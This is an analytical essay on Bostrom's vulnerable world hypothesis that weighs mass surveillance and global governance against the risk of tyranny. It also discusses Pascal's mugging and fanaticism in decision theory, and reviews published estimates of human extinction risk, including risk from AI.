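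Bostrom considers four remedies. One is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping it altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work. Another is to change people's motives, which he thinks would achieve little against easy nukes. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take one willing user, a thousand or a million. If every power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing users (the "apocalyptic residual") helps only when the number needed falls between the reduced number and the original one. That interval is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual removes about 5 per cent of the risk if the possibilities span six powers of ten, and 10 per cent if they span three.

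The remaining options are much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. Bostrom thinks that the two together could stabilise most vulnerabilities. Surveillance alone deals mainly with "easy nukes", the scenario in which individuals or small groups could build nuclear weapons. It does not stop a government from launching a first strike, and Bostrom concedes that better social control may have made past wars bloodier. Regulators can catch polluters after the fact without constantly monitoring individuals. Surveillance also would not have corrected the miscalculated yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

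### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a short vignette. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches the video and may ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings risk arrest. Nobody may take the tag off except in places with their own sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

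The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while other software and staff monitor the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious clip with identities removed, and the clip goes to the authorities only if at least ten vote to send it. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that people could put such a system to other uses.

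Bostrom supposes that the cost of the system might fall to about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The figure illustrates what an affordable system would cost and is not an estimate based on the price of cameras and salaries. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which he expects savings on crime, courts and prisons to cover.

Without universal monitoring, frightened governments might jail anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which today would mean over 8,000 people. At a hundred innocent people per plotter,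 catching 8,000 plotters would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. If each plotter could destroy a city, simply counting the lives of people alive today would favour imprisonment, and side constraints would be the main obstacle to it.

### The case without future generations

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is now 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share that died in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. These would be appalling events, but humanity could recover from them. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but sets it aside, because a much smaller disaster would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance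 or world government.

The interests of living people can therefore justify the system on their own if the risk is large enough. At $10 million per life, a common figure in American cost-benefit analysis, a system costing $1.1 trillion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of losing 1.2 billion people by about one in 11,000. That calculation leaves out the main burden, living under observation. If people would on average want $10,000 a year to put up with the tag, the total cost would rise to $81 trillion a year, and the system would have to cut the yearly probability by about two thirds of a percentage point. Bostrom gives no probability that could settle whether the system would achieve this, and estimates for risks of this kind are unreliable.

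Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis supports surveillance and global government only to the extent that it is probable. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the ground that they are well known, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He therefore does not recommend putting a tag on everyone. But he does argue that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require worldwide real-time surveillance, and that in some scenarios governments would have to build it before anyone made the dangerous discovery. The second claim is more troubling, because it would mean accepting the machinery of a police state before there is a specific threat to point to.

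### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if the world waited until a black ball appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it the next. Building a reliable monitoring system would take years. International agreement could take decades, and he cites the failure to abolish nuclear weapons even though everyone accepted the danger and abolition would have saved trillions of dollars.

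He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it, because a later government might switch it on out of panic or malice. To guard against this, he suggests "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system runs, and each official sees only the information that a particular decision requires. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. Countries without these safeguards might also copy a well-run system.

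The international part of the proposal has fewer safeguards. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He adds that, for this one danger, it would be enough if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else. He is describing what would work against black balls, and he acknowledges that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

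The economist Bryan Caplan had warned of this outcome in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In extracts he posted on the blog Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He found it especially frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday might be used as an excuse for such a government.

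Caplan summarised his reasoning in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, starting from how briefly the worst regimes lasted. Hitler's fell in a war after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet and Chinese governments became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state has to solve the problem of succession. Its future leaders need contact with freer countries to keep up with them, and that contact weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer rivals to keep up with, and, as an essay from the Cato Institute points out, nobody could escape it by emigrating.

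Three regimes are a small sample, and Caplan admitted that his 5 per cent involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of a perpetual tyranny much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. It quotes Toby Ord, who counts a world tyranny as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential; one that ended with humanity's prospects intact would be a dark age.

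Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which heavier policing radicalises people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for such an effect, and Bostrom's own reasoning about motives suggests that it would be modest. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, doubling it should add only about as much.

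### How much tyranny would cancel the benefit

Since a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, anyone who follows maxipok must count it against the surveillance system. Suppose that the system cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point but raises the probability of lasting tyranny by *q* points. Let a free future be worth 100, extinction 0 and a future under tyranny *t*. The cut in extinction risk adds 1 to the expected value. Each extra point of tyranny takes away (100 − *t*)/100. The gain and the loss cancel when

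*q* = 100 / (100 − *t*).

| Value of a future under tyranny (a free future = 100) | Rise in the risk of tyranny that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2 points |
| 0, no better than extinction | 1 point |
| −100, much worse than extinction | half a point |

If surveillance raised the risk of tyranny by five percentage points, it would break even only if life under the tyranny kept 80 per cent of its value.

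The size of the future does not appear in the formula, and multiplying every value by 10¹⁶ does not change the result. Astronomical numbers therefore do not favour surveillance over the risk of a *permanent* tyranny, but they make an enormous difference if the tyranny would end. A thousand-year regime that destroyed everything of value while it lasted would take only a millionth of a billion-year future. On that accounting, it would be worth accepting a thousand years of certain tyranny to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The calculation is different for people now alive, because the tyranny would last the rest of their lives. If it took away a quarter of the value of their remaining years, *t* would be 75, and a four-point rise in the risk of tyranny would cancel the benefit of a one-point cut in the risk of extinction.

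### Futures between the best and the worthless

A surveillance state could also do lasting damage without becoming a tyranny. Bostrom himself worries that people who believe everything is on the record would become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Maxipok gives no weight to such a loss unless it is drastic. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this makes sense only if almost every possible future is either near-best or near-worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy. If Dichotomy holds, the only way to do much good for the far future is to make a near-best future more likely.

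MacAskill and Assadi examine three defences of Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all drift towards the best arrangement over time. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. The second defence is that value has an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, and without one, some futures would be far worse than extinction, so futures would not fall into two neat groups. The third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any society that misses it achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that claim, but answer that different groups may divide up the resources of space. The future could then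 achieve any fraction of the possible value, depending on who controls how much.

MacAskill and Assadi think that some small differences might not fade over millions of years, because of "lock-in", their term for civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly and check the copies against stored originals. A dictator would not need this technology at first, because ten years in power might be enough to secure another twenty, and the technology might arrive in that time. They judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They did not calculate this, but the possibility of lock-in matters even if their estimate is inexact.

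They split the effect of any action into two parts. Existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value the future would otherwise have. Trajectory impact is the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the future's value. For their authoritarian world government, the existential impact is a gain of 1 per cent of the future's value and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5 per cent. A permanent loss of 1 per cent would have cancelled the benefit, so a panopticon that removed the same one-point risk of extinction would have to leave culture, science and politics at least 99 per cent as good as before, for ever.

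Bostrom could accept much of this, since he has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful when plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. He also answers the charge that surveillance makes tyranny more likely by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny by forestalling a cruder one begun in a panic. That is plausible if governments would build such a system after the first disaster anyway. It is much less plausible if the disaster never comes, because the careful project would then be the only source of danger.

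### Narrower safeguards

Many of Bostrom's near-term recommendations are far milder than the panopticon. A few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Laboratories working with dangerous pathogens could check their staff's backgrounds, and suppliers could verify their customers' identities. Funders could ask whether an experiment would help terrorists. In a limited version of the tag proposal, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear one. Most people would be spared the tag, but whoever drew up the list would have great power.

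Ćirković would start earlier, by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without monitoring every part because he knows roughly how the parts fit together. The comparison makes the proposal look easier than it is, since mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. Bostrom would probably answer that the map could itself be dangerous. He warns that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing information that helps an attacker, and an accurate guide to the worst inventions would be an extreme example.

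Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be compatible with freedom if people designed it for that purpose. Apple has more information about its customers than the East German secret police had about most citizens, and in Nielsen's view has done them surprisingly little harm. But Apple can't imprison people, as Nielsen more or less acknowledges, so its record is weak evidence of what a government would do. More usefully, Nielsen observes that most existing surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, which leaves obvious room for improvement. Nielsen wants "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats without infringing other liberties. Nielsen has not produced a design, and remains unsure that the benefits of Bostrom's version would outweigh its drawbacks.

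Bostrom objects that each of the narrower measures covers only some of the possible dangers, perhaps for a limited time. Checks on DNA orders, for example, would not prevent someone from making a bomb from glass and a battery. But they would burden a few companies and laboratories instead of eight billion people, and they address a danger that biologists can already describe. They could also reduce deaths from ordinary outbreaks and accidents, so people now alive have a reason to want them even if there is no civilization-destroying technology to discover.

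## Pascal's mugger and very small probabilities

Checks on DNA orders have a fair chance of doing some good, but the argument from astronomical stakes can also support measures that will almost certainly fail. In an expected-value ranking, a large enough payoff makes up for any probability above zero, however small. Many philosophers think this must be a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake is without giving up principles that nearly everyone accepts.

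### The wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a short dialogue and takes its name from a blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the French mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

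The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers happiness instead. Pascal values each extra happy day as much as the last, without limit, and has no aversion to risk. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days, or 10¹⁸, so the expected gain is

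10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. Every number in the story is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity cannot explain the result.

Pascal's mistake may have been to assign the same probability to every promise. When the mugger was offering livres, Pascal's confidence fell as the offer rose. If it had kept falling at least as fast as the offers grew, no offer could have tempted him. But it is not obvious that his evidence supports that pattern for every strange claim he might hear.

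### A billionth of a billionth

Four years later Bostrom did a similar calculation in earnest. His 2013 paper on existential risk, which also contains the modest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, has a second estimate that includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe. It comes to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gave this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considered a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

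10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom wrote that such a cut is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰ lives, so the printed multiple is too small by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect the argument, because either multiple is overwhelming. Bostrom presented the conclusion as something one might argue, and noted that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this way of adding up value.

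Both calculations work equally well when the demand is for liberty. Suppose the mugger asks for a year of Pascal's freedom, and a year in a cell would deprive Pascal of 365 happy days. The original offer has an expected value of only 100 happy days, so the mugger raises it tenfold, to 10¹⁹ days. The new offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so Pascal agrees to be locked up.

An official could use the 2013 figures to argue for far more coercion. If life imprisonment counts as a whole life lost, imprisoning a billion innocent people would mean losing 10⁹ lives. If it cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, the expected gain would be 10³⁰ lives. For the eight billion people now alive, the same cut is worth only 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of a life, or about a tenth of a second for someone with 40 years left, so the case rests entirely on future people.

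Bostrom's 10⁵² is an estimate about the physical universe, so he cannot raise it whenever someone refuses, as the mugger can. This limits how small a probability can justify action, but the limit is too low to be useful, because a cut in risk would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰ to be worth less than one life. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes much of the remaining difference between the two cases. In this version, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

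Unpredictable side effects are again a good reason to distrust the official's figures, but they do not settle the question of principle. They would settle it only if the chances of raising and lowering the risk cancelled exactly. Anyone who thought there was a slight difference would face Pascal's problem again, because even a slight difference is large when multiplied by astronomical stakes.

### Fifty thousand trades

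Philosophers call the principle behind these verdicts fanaticism. For every probability ε above zero, however small, and every finite value *v*, however large, there is some finite value *V* such that

*V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

On an expected-value ranking, a probability ε of gaining *V* ranks above a certain gain of *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε. If *v* is a billion lives and ε is 10⁻²⁰, *V* has to exceed 10²⁹ lives.

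Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed why the principle is difficult to reject. In their example, you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

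| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night.

There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse some trade along the way, which they call timidity. This means holding that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than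 C, then A is better than C.

Timidity can have implausible consequences, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives, except that one winning case in a hundred will save only 999. The new raffle is plainly better. Each further round multiplies the main prize by ten and lowers the number saved in the bad case by one. After 1,000 rounds in total, the raffle gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody in the bad case. A timid person may have to prefer the original raffle, even though every step was an improvement.

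Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Another problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person must consider it better than any prize it could pay, and would want to give back whatever they won to play again.

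### Wilkinson and Russell

Few philosophers defend fanaticism for its own sake, but Wilkinson does in *In defence of fanaticism*. He thinks our revulsion at it is poor evidence against it. In experiments, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition, but people who misjudge a probability of 1 per cent may still be right about one of 10⁻²⁰.

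Wilkinson then sets a dilemma. Suppose that no prize at probability ε is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If some prize at that probability is still better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the values of both options by a thousand reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If instead no prize at probability ε is better than even the smallest certain good, such as a moment's pleasure, then there must be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as you like, such that a tiny amount of value at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical amount at the lower.

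Wilkinson's main argument concerns the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley. Someone who cares about the total value in the world's history is uncertain how much of it that civilisation contributed. He shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The long shot is then better on almost any theory. But an opponent of fanaticism would go back to preferring the safe option after learning the true figure, whatever it was. They know in advance that research would reverse their decision, yet they cannot reverse it without doing the research.

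Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replied that fanatics also face predictable regret. A fanatic offered two separate St Petersburg gambles, one with slightly better prizes, should choose the better one. But its payout will be finite, and a fanatic would prefer the other gamble, still unplayed, to any finite sum. So the fanatic expects to regret the choice whatever happens. A general ban on predictable regret therefore counts against fanaticism.

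Russell found the same pattern in an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who had objected that a timid person's choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies. The natural principle is that anything far away and unaffected should make no difference to a choice. Let gamble W create 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives at the usual St Petersburg odds, and let X and Y each have the same odds but one life fewer in every case. W is better than X and better than Y, so by the principle two copies of W, one here and one far away, should be better than X here and Y there. But if X and Y are linked to the same coin tosses in the right way, together they always produce exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction when gambles have no upper limit.

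Narrower versions of both principles still support fanaticism, and Russell left the question open. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argued that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when the values become huge. Setting it aside is reasonable in Pascal's case and even more reasonable in the case of the billion prisoners, because the calculation is the official's only case against them.

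The results also leave open whether it is permissible to carry out the best option. Beckstead and Thomas do not commit to the view that one should always choose it, and they defend their dominance principles for uncomplicated cases with "no violations of rights". One such principle is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

### What the ways out cost

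The simplest way to resist the mugger is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose that no future can be worth more than a thousand times the lives of everyone now alive. A 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk is then worth less than a ten-millionth of a life, and the mugger cannot improve his offer by adding zeros. But extra goods near the limit add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the limit, you should refuse one more second of misery on tails in exchange for raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years.

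A limit on how bad things can get would be even worse than a limit on how good they can get, especially when the question is about coercion. If badness is limited, a regime that has already imprisoned enough people does almost no further moral harm by imprisoning more. But if only goodness is limited, the mugger can threaten enormous harm instead of promising enormous benefits.

Risk aversion offers limited protection against the mugger. Under the ordinary theory, a risk-averse person gets less and less from each extra unit of a good, and this defeats the mugger only if the total has a ceiling. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes by adjusting the probabilities. If Pascal squares the probability of winning, his 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻³², and the mugger has to promise more than 10³² days instead of 10¹⁶, which he can do just as easily.

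For extinction, the same adjustment can strengthen the case for coercion. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, squaring reduces the weight of that chance to 81 per cent, but a tiny increase in the chance then counts 1.8 times as much as before. Because extinction is the bad outcome here, an aversion to bad outcomes is a reason to do more to prevent it.

The third escape is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Wilkinson reports Monton as arguing that maximising expected value works well over a long run of gambles, but that a person lives only once. Wilkinson answers that a great many people make moral choices, so long shots will succeed for the group. This gives little support to gambles with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, because if eight billion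 people each took one every second, they would wait about 400 years on average for one success.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off deals with the mugger, because his prize is nearly impossible. It does not automatically exclude the 2013 calculation. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, the probabilities of survival and extinction are both far above any sensible cut-off, and raising the chance of survival by 10⁻²⁰ leaves them there. Excluding the calculation requires ignoring small *changes* in probability, which leads to disaster when the effects of many small acts add up.

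Suppose that a regulator ignores any risk below one in a million, and that laboratories run 100,000 experiments a year, each with one chance in ten million of releasing a germ that kills everyone. If the regulator considers the experiments one at a time, it will approve them all, though together they carry a risk of extinction of about 1 per cent a year, or about 50 per cent over 70 years. This would be a mistake even if future generations didn't count, because each experiment causes 800 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, which would justify a good deal of regulation.

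The obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to all the experiments together, but the result then depends on whether the regulator adds up the risk for one laboratory, one country or one century. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring improbable states makes decisions depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In politics this would invite abuse. A government could bundle a useless restriction with effective ones until the package cleared the cut-off, and an opponent could split a useful programme into parts until each one fell below it.

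A cut-off can also make your choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a ticket gives you a one in 10,000 chance of entering a second draw, which offers a one in 1,000 chance of a vast prize. Your overall chance is one in ten million. With the same cut-off, you would sell the ticket for a penny now but refuse a fortune for it if you reached the second draw.

The cut-off also has no effect on probabilities just above it. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by two in a million still counts in full, and with 10¹⁶ future people it is worth 20 billion lives.

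### One policy and many small acts

Defenders of longtermism often answer that this debate is irrelevant because the probabilities involved are not very small. Published estimates of extinction risk this century are commonly one per cent or more, or a sizeable fraction of one per cent, and a state that regulates an entire industry might shift such a risk appreciably. Critics reply that a particular measure may have little effect even on a large risk. Even if the risk is 10 per cent, detaining one researcher or closing one laboratory may change it by less than one part in a billion.

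Greaves and MacAskill have compared small cuts in extinction risk to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though it is very unlikely to matter on any one journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but explains it as a way of reducing a larger overall risk, and denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. That seems right, and it favours judging coercion by whole policies more than by single acts. But grouping acts together does less to raise the odds of success against extinction than against car crashes. A seat-belt law covers millions of journeys, so it will almost certainly save lives. A law against some extinction risk concerns an event that can happen only once, and even if everyone obeys, the law may have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction.

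In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) examines how much the longtermist case depends on such chances. He compares an intervention aimed at the far future with one that does good now. In his models, the value of civilisation can grow over time, but each year there is some probability that an unrelated event wipes out whatever difference the far-future intervention made.

In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, civilisation expands through space, and its value grows with the cube of time. We give at least one chance in 1,000 to a yearly wipe-out rate of one in a million or lower, so that the effect would last a million years or more on average. We also give at least one chance in a million to a future in which the average star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. The longtermist option then has over a hundred billion times the expected value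 of the alternative. If the two conditions are independent and each has only its minimum probability, the chance that both hold is one in a billion, before we multiply by the chance that the intervention prevents anything.

Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. For everyone else, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, such as how long our influence will last. Defenders of the longtermist case therefore can't dismiss the Pascal's mugging objection by pointing out that extinction is fairly likely, because the probability that a measure works, its effect lasts and the future is enormous, all together, can still be tiny.

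Critics can't use Pascal's mugger against every case. Suppose that confining everyone on Earth for a year would cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred million, after allowing for every side effect. People routinely take chances of that size seriously. Among those now alive, the measure would save eight million expected lives, or at most 800 million years of life, but eight billion years would be lost to confinement, so it would do more harm than good. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people, it would save ten trillion expected lives, and the good would far outweigh the harm. The good would still outweigh the harm if we capped the value of the future at a thousand times the value of the lives of everyone now alive. Anyone who rejects the measure even then needs an objection that does not depend on the probability being small.

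## Estimates of the risk of human extinction

A more basic objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probabilities in them. An official who wanted to confine people because it would cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand could not calculate that figure from past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. Every published estimate is a judgment, and the judgments of well-informed people differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

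### Where the estimates come from

For years the most quoted estimate came from *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He combined separate guesses for each danger, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together. He based these guesses on his own reading of the evidence and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

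The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to get better estimates through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and revised them after discussion in teams. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

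The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The groups disagreed most about AI. The experts gave a 3 per cent chance that it will cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent.

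Months of argument hardly changed either group's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when no result was likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

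In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held another discussion, this time between eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Much of their dispute was about timing, since their estimates for a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the skeptics.

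The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the round of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's people, a threshold far short of extinction.

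The estimate that caused the most alarm came from one researcher rather than a survey. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied on X that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's own estimate of ">10% within the next decade", which came with no explanation of how Hubinger reached it. Fortune (2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

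The tournament experts' 3 per cent, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.4 per cent a decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times higher. Some of the difference may reflect new evidence, because the tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT and AI has advanced a great deal since, but there is no shared method for estimating how much.

### Why critics distrust them

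Humans have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases had together carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. Some philosophers discount this evidence because only survivors can observe it. AI and engineered germs have no such record, so forecasters reason by analogy, and their estimates depend heavily on which analogy they choose. In the 2023 project, the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, while the skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly.

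Forecasters' accuracy on easier questions might show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback on such forecasts arrives too slowly for ordinary forecasting contests to work well. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On one of them, the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did. Over all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

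The wording of a question can also change the answer dramatically. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples of unlikely events. One of the institute's staff, replying to a comment on the announcement, thought experts would be less suggestible because most had settled views. That is plausible, but an effect only a hundredth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of several thousand.

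Estimates also depend on who makes them. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who think a danger is grave are more likely to study it, and journalists are more likely to quote the highest numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

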